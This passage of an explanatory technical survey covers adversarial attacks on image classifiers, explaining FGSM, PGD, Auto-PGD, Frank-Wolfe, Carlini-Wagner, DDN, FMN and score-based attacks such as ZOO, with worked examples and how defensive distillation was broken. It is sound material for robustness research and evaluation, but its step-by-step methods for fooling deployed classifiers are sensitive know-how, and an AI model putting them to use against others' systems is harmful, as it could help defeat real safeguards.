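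In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation directly. Their algorithm takes a straight line between two images and finds every point where a ReLU network passes from one linear piece to the next. They found many pieces between a clean image and its FGSM example, whereas the strictest form of the linear explanation would put both on the same piece. For normally trained networks, the line towards the FGSM example typically crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction, though in about a quarter of cases it crossed no more than the random line did.

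Many pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients along the way, and found that they differed by more than 250% on average. They conclude that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false, and it certainly is for those networks. Networks trained to resist attacks also had fewer pieces, by up to a factor of five, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that too much linearity is the problem.

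FGSM's success is consistent with the measurement because the attack requires much less than linearity. It uses only the signs of the gradient's components. If the gradient tripled in length without changing direction, it would differ by 200% but every sign would stay the same. Even if many signs change along the way, the attack can work as long as enough of them stay correct. FGSM's success is therefore only weak evidence that networks are linear.

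Linearity does seem to explain adversarial examples in untrained networks. When weights are random, their products with the pixels mostly cancel, so the score grows far more slowly with the number of pixels than the change an attacker can cause. Tanay and Griffin's objection therefore doesn't apply. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step along the gradient is enough to fool two-layer networks with random weights. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers by showing that the gradient hardly changes within a large ball around the image. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for units other than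 ReLU. These results don't extend to random networks whose depth grows fast enough with the input size, because such networks compute almost the same output for every image and so have no adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour. Judging by Sotoudeh and Thakur's networks, it often doesn't, at least over the distance that FGSM moves.

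### Many steps

Iterative FGSM, also called the basic iterative method, recomputes the gradient at each step because the gradient can change as the image moves. It starts from the clean image and takes several small steps along the sign of the gradient. The version of PGD that Mądry and colleagues made standard uses a random starting point instead. Under ℓ∞, PGD runs as follows.

1. Choose each δᵢ at random between −ε and ε, add δ to the clean image and clip to valid pixel values.
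2. Compute the input gradient g at the current image, with one forward and one backward pass.
3. Add α · sign(g), where α is the step size.
4. Project: replace δ with the nearest perturbation that is within the budget.
5. Clip the image to the range from 0 to 1 again.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.
7. Restart from a new random point, and count the attack as successful if any of the runs changes the label.

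Step 3 is FGSM with α in place of ε. Mądry and colleagues use the sign partly for convenience, because each pixel then moves by exactly α whatever the gradient's size. For an ℓ2 budget, the matching step is α · g / ‖g‖₂, which has length α.

The projection is simple in both norms. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo derive the two formulas:

- ℓ∞: replace each δᵢ with max(−ε, min(ε, δᵢ))
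- ℓ2: multiply δ by min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, projection reduces a pixel change of 10/255 to 8/255 and leaves a change of −3/255 as it is. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it multiplies every coordinate of a perturbation of length 0.8 by 0.625, which preserves the direction. Clipping to valid pixel values afterwards can't make the perturbation exceed either budget, because it only moves pixels closer to their clean values.

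The table shows what repeating the gradient step achieves on the toy classifier with the extra unit. PGD starts from the clean image instead of a random point, with ε = 10/255 and α = 2/255. Changes are in units of 1/255 and are positive if they are in the direction FGSM would take.

| Step | Change to pixels 1, 3 and 4 | Change to pixel 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.111 |
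| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | −0.015 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | −0.007 |

At step 2 the second pixel passes the point where the unit switches on. Its gradient changes sign, so PGD moves the pixel back, and the attack succeeds at step 5. At step 6 the other three pixels would move to 12, but the projection returns them to 10. From then on the second pixel alternates between 2 and 4 and never lands on 3, where the score would be lowest. A fixed step size often causes this kind of oscillation. The last image therefore isn't always the best one, so it helps to keep the best image found so far.

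### Step size and step count

A pixel can move at most α times the number of steps. After a random start, it may be at one edge of its allowed range when the best value is at the other edge, 2ε away. The table compares FGSM with settings from Mądry and colleagues and from *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study of networks that classify pictures of clothing.

| Attack | ε | α | Steps | Farthest travel |
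|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | any | ε | 1 | ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.3ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, for training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, hardest test | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5ε |
| Durgule | 0.1 or 0.2 | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |

The two shorter PGD settings can't move every pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

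Extra steps eventually add little. Durgule found that the average loss levelled off before step 20 at both budgets. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, saw the same plateau on stronger models except with extremely small step sizes, which did not give better final results. They warn against judging an attack by its number of iterations. A 1,000-step PGD attack may stop improving after the first few dozen steps.

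Besides taking more steps, PGD can use more computation by restarting from new random points. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, 40 steps from one random start reduced accuracy to 93.2%. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps from one start, and to 90.4% with 40 steps from each of 20 starts. Using 100 steps from each of 20 starts reduced it to 89.3%, but required 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes per image, compared with one of each for FGSM.

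### How good are the maxima that PGD finds?

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima within the budget, and a gradient method can stop at any of them. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at perturbations about as far apart as random points in the ball, with angles close to 90 degrees between them. But for each image the final losses were tightly grouped, with no outliers, both on ordinary networks and on networks trained to resist PGD.

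Mądry and colleagues conjecture from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much better maxima than PGD does. A network that resists PGD should then resist every such "first-order" attack. They acknowledge that there could be a few isolated, much higher maxima that gradient methods don't find. The sample of images was also small, although they searched each one thoroughly, with 100,000 starts.

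Runs from different starts can reach similar losses but end on different sides of a decision boundary. In the MNIST figures above, for example, the extra 19 starts changed the outcome for nearly 3% of the images. The conjecture is also about the loss, and a high loss doesn't always mean a wrong label. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. With ten classes, the true class can still rank first with a probability just above 10%, which gives a loss of about 2.3. But a loss as low as 0.7 can go with a wrong label if one other class has nearly all of the remaining probability.

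*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two perturbations of the same image at ε = 8/255. The first raised the loss to 1.20 but failed, because the true class kept 30% of the probability and its nearest rival had only 20%. The second reached a loss of only 1.06 but succeeded, because a single wrong class had 57% and the true class 35%. PGD would select the first because its loss is higher. A better optimiser would not fix this, because the loss is the wrong quantity to maximise.

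### Why networks trained on FGSM examples fall to PGD

Training against an attack requires running it on every batch, so FGSM's speed makes it attractive. Mądry and colleagues compared three ways of training the same wide network on CIFAR-10. The table shows the network's accuracy at ε = 8/255.

| Trained on | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
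| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network classified FGSM examples more accurately than clean images, which is suspicious. The attacker uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about the label, and the network can learn to recognise it. Researchers call this label leaking. Mądry and colleagues attribute it to the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces. When ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, and training on FGSM examples then works reasonably well.

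The toy classifier shows how a network can resist FGSM but not PGD. Its extra unit bends the loss so that FGSM fails at 10/255, even though some perturbations within that budget change the label. Training on FGSM examples favors networks whose loss curves this way, because the training loss is computed only at the point where the single step lands.

In many runs the failure comes suddenly, and researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and saw its accuracy under ten-step PGD fall from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM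 and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0 over the same interval, so the FGSM step no longer pointed toward a damaging perturbation.

The training loss does not push the collapsed network back toward robustness. When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust version of the network to the collapsed one, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level while about three quarters of the robustness disappeared. The collapsed network is a case of gradient masking, in which gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Weak iterative attacks also fail to reveal the collapse. Under PGD with three steps of 2/255, accuracy appeared to rise to 86%, but three such steps move a pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting value, and ten-step PGD broke the same network.

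Several remedies widen the set of examples that the network trains on. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), like Mądry and colleagues, attributes the collapse to the limited directions of a single step. According to *SORA* (2026), adding a random start to FGSM training can prevent the collapse, and other methods adjust the step size or penalise unusual examples. Pan notes that the failure has returned in new forms after each fix. Pan's own method also alters the training loss and resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. None of the runs with this safeguard collapsed.

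### What later optimisers change

Auto-PGD, from Croce and Hein, removes the need to choose the step size α. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and checks its progress at fixed iterations (22, 41, 57, 70 and so on in a run of 100). It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then at an unchanged step size. After halving, it returns to the best image found so far. In the toy example, returning to step 5 and halving α to 1/255 would put the second pixel exactly on 3. Auto-PGD also adds momentum, so each move includes part of the previous one.

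Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but its average robust accuracy was only slightly lower, at 54.0% compared with 54.8% for the version of PGD that most often did best. When that version instead maximised the gap between the largest wrong-class logit and the true-class logit, the average fell to 50.4%. Changing the loss therefore reduced accuracy several times as much as changing the optimiser. This fits a narrow reading of Mądry and colleagues' conjecture, in which PGD comes close to the best attack possible with gradients of a given loss, but which loss to use remains open.

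Liu and colleagues therefore change the loss during the attack, first lowering the probability of the true class and then raising that of the most probable wrong class. *Constrained Gradient Descent* reports that a loss designed to put the target class ahead by any margin, however small, helped Auto-PGD find between 0.5% and 12.3% more adversarial examples on average, depending on the dataset and model. It also criticises the projection because it can undo part of the progress towards a wrong label.

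In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) criticize the sign step. Taking the sign of a gradient entry is the same as dividing it by its absolute value, so they describe PGD as setting its step size from the current gradient alone. They instead scale the step by gradients accumulated over the whole run, and report gains mainly in transfer attacks.

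Frank-Wolfe attacks do without the projection. At each step the attacker finds the perturbation v that would be best if the loss were linear, using the solutions from the previous section: ε · sign(g) for ℓ∞, εg/‖g‖₂ for ℓ2, and for ℓ1 a change of ε to the single coordinate with the largest derivative. The new perturbation is a weighted average of the old one and v:

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv

An average of two perturbations within the budget is also within the budget, so no projection is needed. A common choice is γ = 2/(k + 2) at step k, counting from 0. The first step then has γ = 1, which under ℓ∞ gives the FGSM perturbation. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced a version with momentum and proved that it converges at a rate of 1/√T after T steps.

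Frank-Wolfe is most attractive under ℓ1, where PGD's projection has no simple formula. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two on a CIFAR-10 network with 94.4% clean accuracy. With an ℓ1 budget of 64/255 and ten steps, Frank-Wolfe lowered accuracy to 92.1% by changing fewer than three coordinates per image on average. PGD changed nearly 3,000 coordinates and left accuracy at 94.2%. Frank-Wolfe took about 0.013 seconds per image, while PGD took 1.3. More elaborate variants, including one with momentum, gained almost nothing over the basic method.

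These results reflect the ℓ1 setting more than the general merits of the two methods. The budget was so small that neither attack did much damage. PGD spread it across many coordinates, changing each by less than a ten-thousandth, while Frank-Wolfe starts by putting the whole budget on one coordinate. Under ℓ∞, the projection is a single clipping operation, so avoiding it saves little time.

### What the attacker reads from the victim

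An attacker who runs FGSM or PGD supplies the image and its true class, or a target class. They don't need the training data. From the victim they need:

- the architecture and weights, together with any preprocessing, so that they can run backpropagation from the loss to the pixels;
- the logits or probabilities for the current image, from which they compute the loss. Auto-PGD also compares the losses of different images to decide when to halve its step;
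- the input gradient. For ℓ∞ FGSM, only the signs of one gradient matter, which is 268,203 signs for Inception-v3. PGD with 20 steps and three starts uses 60 such gradients, or about 16 million signs. The ℓ2 version also uses the relative sizes of the entries;
- the predicted label, to check whether the attack has worked.

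## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack find a small perturbation?

Unlike PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack, so it has no budget ε. Carlini and Wagner start from the same targeted problem as Szegedy and colleagues, but for the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, with C(x + δ) = t and x + δ in [0, 1]

An optimiser can't work with the condition C(x + δ) = t directly. The label stays the same until the image crosses a class boundary and then jumps, so there is no gradient to follow. They therefore choose a function f that is zero or negative when the victim predicts t and positive otherwise, and minimise

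‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with x + δ in [0, 1]

The constant c again balances the two aims, but here a larger c puts more weight on getting the wrong label and less on keeping δ small. Szegedy and colleagues had used cross-entropy as f. Carlini and Wagner compared different choices of f to find which works best, and compared ways of keeping the pixel values valid.

### The margin loss

Their ℓ2 attack uses

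f(x') = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ )

The difference inside f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit. With κ = 0, f falls to zero when the two logits are equal and stays at zero if the target's logit rises further. From then on, the optimiser can reduce the sum only by making δ smaller. For an untargeted attack, the difference is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes.

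A positive κ makes the optimiser continue until the target class leads by κ, which takes a longer perturbation. The toy classifier's score is the margin between its two classes, so κ = 0.15 would double the length of δ from 0.055 to 0.11. A higher κ also makes the example more likely to fool other models. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data. The share of examples built against the first network that also fooled the second rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20.

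Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven objectives, each with three ways of enforcing the pixel limits. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of δ on MNIST for random target classes. Where an attack sometimes failed, its success rate is in brackets and the average covers only the successes.

| Objective | Change of variables | Clipping inside f | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
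| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| Margin in probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Margin in probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 4.20 | 3.47 |
| Margin in logits | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Margin in logits, smoothed | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |

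Carlini and Wagner describe a threefold difference in quality between the best objective and the worst, though their results don't quite support their claim that cross-entropy is the worst. Cross-entropy always succeeded, with perturbations 20% to 27% longer than those from the logit margin. The three objectives that use probabilities without a logarithm did far worse, failing on at least a quarter of the images. With either kind of clipping, their successful perturbations were roughly two to five times as long as those from the logit margin.

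The shape of the softmax makes it hard to find a single c that suits an objective based on probabilities. Along a straight line from the clean image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and then steep. An optimiser needs a very large c to leave the flat part, and for one of these objectives the average was a million. On the steep part the same c is far too large, and the optimiser moves towards the target class without keeping δ short. The logit margin falls at a steadier rate, so a single c can suit the whole path.

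Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for cross-entropy, where it is less convincing. When the target's probability is tiny, the gradient of its logarithm is almost the same as the gradient of the logit margin, so the loss isn't flat at the start of the path. A likelier reason is that cross-entropy never reaches zero and keeps falling as the model's confidence in the target rises, even after the label has changed.

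### Keeping the pixels valid

The change of variables replaces each pixel with a function of a new variable vᵢ:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel lies between 0 and 1 for any vᵢ, so the optimiser can adjust v freely.

Clipping after each step changes the image without updating the optimiser's internal state, which can disrupt methods that carry momentum from earlier steps. Clipping inside f makes the derivative zero once a pixel variable has gone well past 1, so the optimiser gets no gradient to lower it, even when that would help. With the logit margin, clipping after each step did as well as tanh, while clipping inside f made perturbations about 20% longer, so the tanh formula matters much less than the loss.

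Carlini and Wagner use the Adam optimiser, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent found equally short perturbations but took longer. They also start from several random points near the image to reduce the risk of a poor local minimum. Finally, they round the pixel values to 8 bits, and if rounding undoes the attack, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

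### Searching for c

The toy classifier shows what c does. Its score at x + δ is 0.15 + w · δ, so the ℓ2 attack with κ = 0 minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0.15 + w · δ, 0)

While the score is positive, the gradient of this sum is 2δ + cw, which is zero at δ = −(c/2)w. The score there is 0.15 − 3.75c, because w · w = 7.5. With c = 0.02 the score stops at 0.075 and the attack fails. With c = 0.04 it reaches 0, where the classifier no longer predicts the positive class, and

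δ = −0.02w = (−0.04, 0.02, −0.01, 0.03)

The length of this δ is about 0.055, which matches the exact answer for a linear model. Any larger c gives the same minimum but makes it harder to find by gradient descent. With c = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the first step would go to −0.1w, which is five times too far.

The right c depends on the image. On the toy classifier it is 2f(x)/‖w‖₂², where f(x) is the clean score, so an image with ten times the score needs ten times the c. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. For 70% of images, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best that any c could give, and for 98% it was within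 30%.

This search makes the attack require a lot of computation. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 forward and backward passes per image. That is 10,000 times as many as a 20-step PGD run. Many of these steps were a precaution, since Adam usually came close to its final answer within 1,000 steps. Rony and colleagues used nine values of c and stopped early when progress ended, but still needed an average of 54,007 gradients per MNIST image.

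### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f to estimate how much that pixel contributed. It then resets the pixel that contributed least to its clean value and freezes it there. It stops when the ℓ2 attack can no longer succeed by changing only the remaining pixels. On the toy classifier, this would freeze the third, second and fourth pixels in turn and leave a change of −0.075 to the first. On ImageNet, the attack reached a random target class by changing 410 of the 89,401 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner say no earlier published ℓ0 attack had achieved targeted errors on ImageNet.

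The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm is nonzero only for the largest entry of δ. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the optimiser reduces the first and lets the second grow, then does the reverse, and makes little progress. The ℓ∞ attack instead penalises every change larger than a threshold τ. Whenever all the changes are below τ, it lowers τ by 10% and continues from the current solution. The gain over earlier attacks was smaller for ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, the average ℓ∞ size of the perturbation was 0.013, compared with 0.014 for iterative FGSM.

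### From distances to success rates

Let d(x) be the size of the smallest successful perturbation that an attack finds for an image, or 0 if the victim already gets the image wrong. Then

robust accuracy at ε = share of test images with d(x) > ε

and the rest are errors at that budget. If the distances for four images are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, accuracy is 50% at ε = 0.5 and 25% at ε = 1. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD would need a separate run for each ε.

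Rony and colleagues applied this to MNIST, using the smallest perturbation that any of three attacks found for each image. An ordinary network had 40.8% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 and 9.2% at 2.0. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples had 67.3% and 38.6% accuracy at the same budgets.

The whole curve can matter when comparing models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks at a range of ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. They also point out that more computation can only shorten the distances an attack finds, so if a new defence already looks worse after a quick attack than an old one does after a thorough attack, there is no need to attack it further.

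### Defensive distillation

The attack became well known for breaking defensive distillation, a defence by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. Distillation uses a softmax with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The model's owner proceeds as follows.

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Use it to give every training image a set of probabilities instead of a single label, for example 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
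3. Train a second network of the same shape on these soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set T to 1 and put the second network into use.

Soft labels were meant to reduce overfitting, and therefore the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. Papernot and colleagues reported that the defence cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

The last step accounts for most of that drop. During training the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times as large, and after training they are no longer divided. Carlini and Wagner measured an average total size of 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Suppose the true class's logit in an ordinary network is 5 higher than the next largest, which gives the second class a probability of about 0.7%. After distillation the gap is 500 and that probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. Standard 32-bit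 arithmetic rounds this to 0, so the true class has a probability of exactly 1, and both the loss and its computed gradient at every pixel are 0. An attack that relies on this gradient can't move away from the clean image, even if the class boundary is as close as before, an effect called gradient masking.

The logits don't saturate. Multiplying the toy classifier's weights by 100 raises its score from 0.15 to 15 and shrinks the cross-entropy gradient from 0.46w to about 0.00003w, but the gradient of the logit margin grows to 100w. Every image still gets the same label, so the smallest δ is still −0.02w, and the binary search only has to find a c of 0.0004 instead of 0.04.

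In a short first paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired one of the attacks that had failed. This attack sets the most influential pixels fully on or fully off. Their main repair was to divide the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the gradient. The repaired attack reached the chosen target class for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, so distillation had not made the network safer.

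Using logits isn't enough on its own, since the original version of that attack used them and also failed. It gave equal weight to changes in every logit, including those of classes that had no chance of being predicted. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 has no effect on the prediction, but it could stop the attack from picking a useful pixel, and distillation made such changes 100 times larger. The margin loss avoids this because it involves only the logits of the target class and the highest-scoring other class.

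The three full Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on 100% of the images for distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. That conclusion is fair for MNIST, where distillation made random-target ℓ2 perturbations about 25% longer and the temperature had almost no correlation with their length. On CIFAR-10, distillation made them about 80% longer, though they were still small, averaging 0.60.

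The loss made more difference than the optimiser. The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which had also failed on distilled networks, worked once it used the logit margin. FGSM is an unexplained exception, because it still failed when the logits were divided by T. Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. With κ = 40, the distilled network misclassified almost all the examples they computed on an ordinary network.

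### Faster minimum-norm attacks

DeepFool is slightly older than the Carlini-Wagner attack and doesn't need the constant c. It treats the network as linear around the current image, calculates the shortest step to a class boundary, takes that step and repeats until the label changes. On the toy classifier, one step gives the exact answer. On a real network, DeepFool is quick, but it stops at the first adversarial example it reaches and doesn't search for a closer one.

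Rony and colleagues' decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack also avoids the search for c. It keeps δ at a set length and moves it in the direction of the loss gradient. DDN reduces the length by 5% if the current image fools the victim and increases it by 5% otherwise. The perturbation therefore moves back and forth across the boundary while its direction improves. The table gives Rony and colleagues' results for untargeted attacks, with the average ℓ2 length first and the average number of gradients per image second.

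| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, up to 90,000 steps | 1.40; 54,007 | 0.154; 36,009 | 0.469; 21,309 |
| DeepFool | 1.97; 98 | 0.180; 25 | 0.380; 41 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.46; 100 | 0.150; 100 | 0.383; 100 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.42; 1,000 | 0.148; 1,000 | 0.362; 1,000 |

DDN came within 5% of the Carlini-Wagner result on MNIST with about 1/540 of the gradients, and did better on the other two datasets. It attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in under ten minutes, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 35 hours. DeepFool's averages make it look slightly better than it was because they leave out failures, which were a quarter of the images on MNIST. DeepFool did much worse on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, where its distances implied an accuracy of 93.1% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, compared with 73.0% for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 69.9% for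 DDN.

The ImageNet column also contradicts Carlini and Wagner's own comparison, in which perturbations averaged 0.32 in length for their attack and 0.91 for DeepFool. Both studies attacked Inception-v3, but used different implementations and images.

DDN works only for ℓ2, because it always rescales δ to the full set length, which makes sparse perturbations hard to find. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which handles ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. FMN shrinks δ only when δ exceeds the current size limit, and it uses the logit margin instead of cross-entropy. Until it first succeeds, it sets the limit to the current size of δ plus the ratio of the margin to the dual norm of the gradient. At the toy classifier's clean image, this limit is exactly the minimum perturbation size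 for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Pintor and colleagues report that FMN is clearly better than earlier ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, running faster and finding smaller perturbations, and that it performs similarly to the best ℓ2 attacks. *HO-FMN* (2024) adds an automatic search for FMN's settings.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack scored 100% if, on every image, it matched the smallest perturbation found by any attack. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and Auto-PGD tied for first place at 92.9%, and FMN scored 90.8%. Auto-PGD is a fixed-budget attack, so the benchmark searched for the smallest ε at which it succeeded. Under ℓ0, a newer attack, σ-zero, scored 98.4%, compared with 85.3% for FMN.

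The Carlini-Wagner attack's score on an undefended CIFAR-10 network ranged from 65% to 96%, depending on which of five libraries was used. The attack was limited to 2,000 passes, and one weaker version uses these up faster because it computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin separately. The limit also rules out the long search that the attack was designed for, so these scores don't show what a full run could achieve.

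In the most recent comparison, Scionis and colleagues built teams of minimum-norm attacks and kept the shortest perturbation for each image. Their ℓ2 team includes two attacks, ALMA and PDGD, that adjust the weight on misclassification during a single run instead of repeating the run for each c. The selection procedure left DDN out of the ℓ2 team, and the Carlini-Wagner attack wasn't among the candidates. They compared the teams with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes two versions of Auto-PGD. On 13 networks not used to choose the teams, at the usual budgets and with 12,000 passes per image, the ℓ2 team matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 and lowered measured accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more. The ℓ∞ team matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points.

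## How can an attacker work from scores alone?

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all need the victim's input gradient. An attacker who sees only class scores can't compute it by backpropagation, but can estimate it by changing a pixel slightly, querying the victim again and measuring how the scores change. Doing this for every pixel of a large image takes hundreds of thousands of queries, so most research on score-based attacks is about reducing that number.

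### One pixel at a time

The derivative of a loss L with respect to pixel i is roughly

(L(x + heᵢ) − L(x)) / h

where eᵢ is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and h is a small step. This is a finite difference. On the toy classifier, the attacker can apply it directly to the score. They query the clean image and then raise each pixel by h = 0.01 in turn.

| Query | Score | Change divided by h |
|---|---|---|
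| Clean image | 0.150 | |
| Pixel 1 raised | 0.170 | 2 |
| Pixel 2 raised | 0.140 | −1 |
| Pixel 3 raised | 0.155 | 0.5 |
| Pixel 4 raised | 0.135 | −1.5 |

With five queries, the attacker recovers w exactly, including every sign. The attacker can then build the best ℓ∞ perturbation for any budget, just as someone with the weights could.

On a nonlinear network, the result is only approximate. A smaller h reduces the error, but the change in the score may then be too small to detect. If the toy classifier reported its score to three decimals, a step of 0.0001 would leave all five readings at 0.150.

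The symmetric difference is more accurate:

(L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

When an attacker estimates the gradient from scores, the error of a symmetric difference shrinks with h², where h is the step size, while that of a one-sided difference shrinks with h. However, a symmetric difference takes two queries per pixel value. For Inception-v3, which has 268,203 input values, one gradient takes 268,204 queries with one-sided differences and 536,406 with symmetric ones. A white-box attacker gets the same gradient from one forward and one backward pass. Twenty steps of PGD with symmetric differences would take 10.7 million queries, which would have cost over $25,000 per image at Clarifai's 2018 price.

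### A Carlini-Wagner attack without the weights

ZOO, by Chen and colleagues, is named after zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. It minimises the same kind of objective as the Carlini-Wagner attack, ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ). The Carlini-Wagner attack needs the logits and the gradient, which a score-based attacker doesn't have.

In place of the logits, ZOO uses the logarithms of the probabilities:

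f(x') = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ log pᵢ − log pₜ, −κ )

Chen and colleagues explain that the logarithm stops one very large probability from dominating the others. With log probabilities in place of logits, f still equals the logit margin exactly, because softmax gives log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ. This holds as long as the victim doesn't round a small probability to zero.

ZOO replaces backpropagation with symmetric differences (step size h = 0.0001), a method Chen and colleagues call "pseudo back propagation". It has the same objective as its white-box counterpart, and only the source of the gradient makes it black-box. An attacker can make the same substitution in PGD or any other gradient attack.

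ZOO picks a coordinate at random, estimates its derivative with two queries and updates that coordinate with Adam, so it can change the image without first estimating the full gradient. In practice it handles 128 coordinates at a time, which takes 256 queries. One extra query at the current image gives an estimate of the second derivative for every coordinate in the batch, for use in Newton's method, but Adam turned out to be faster.

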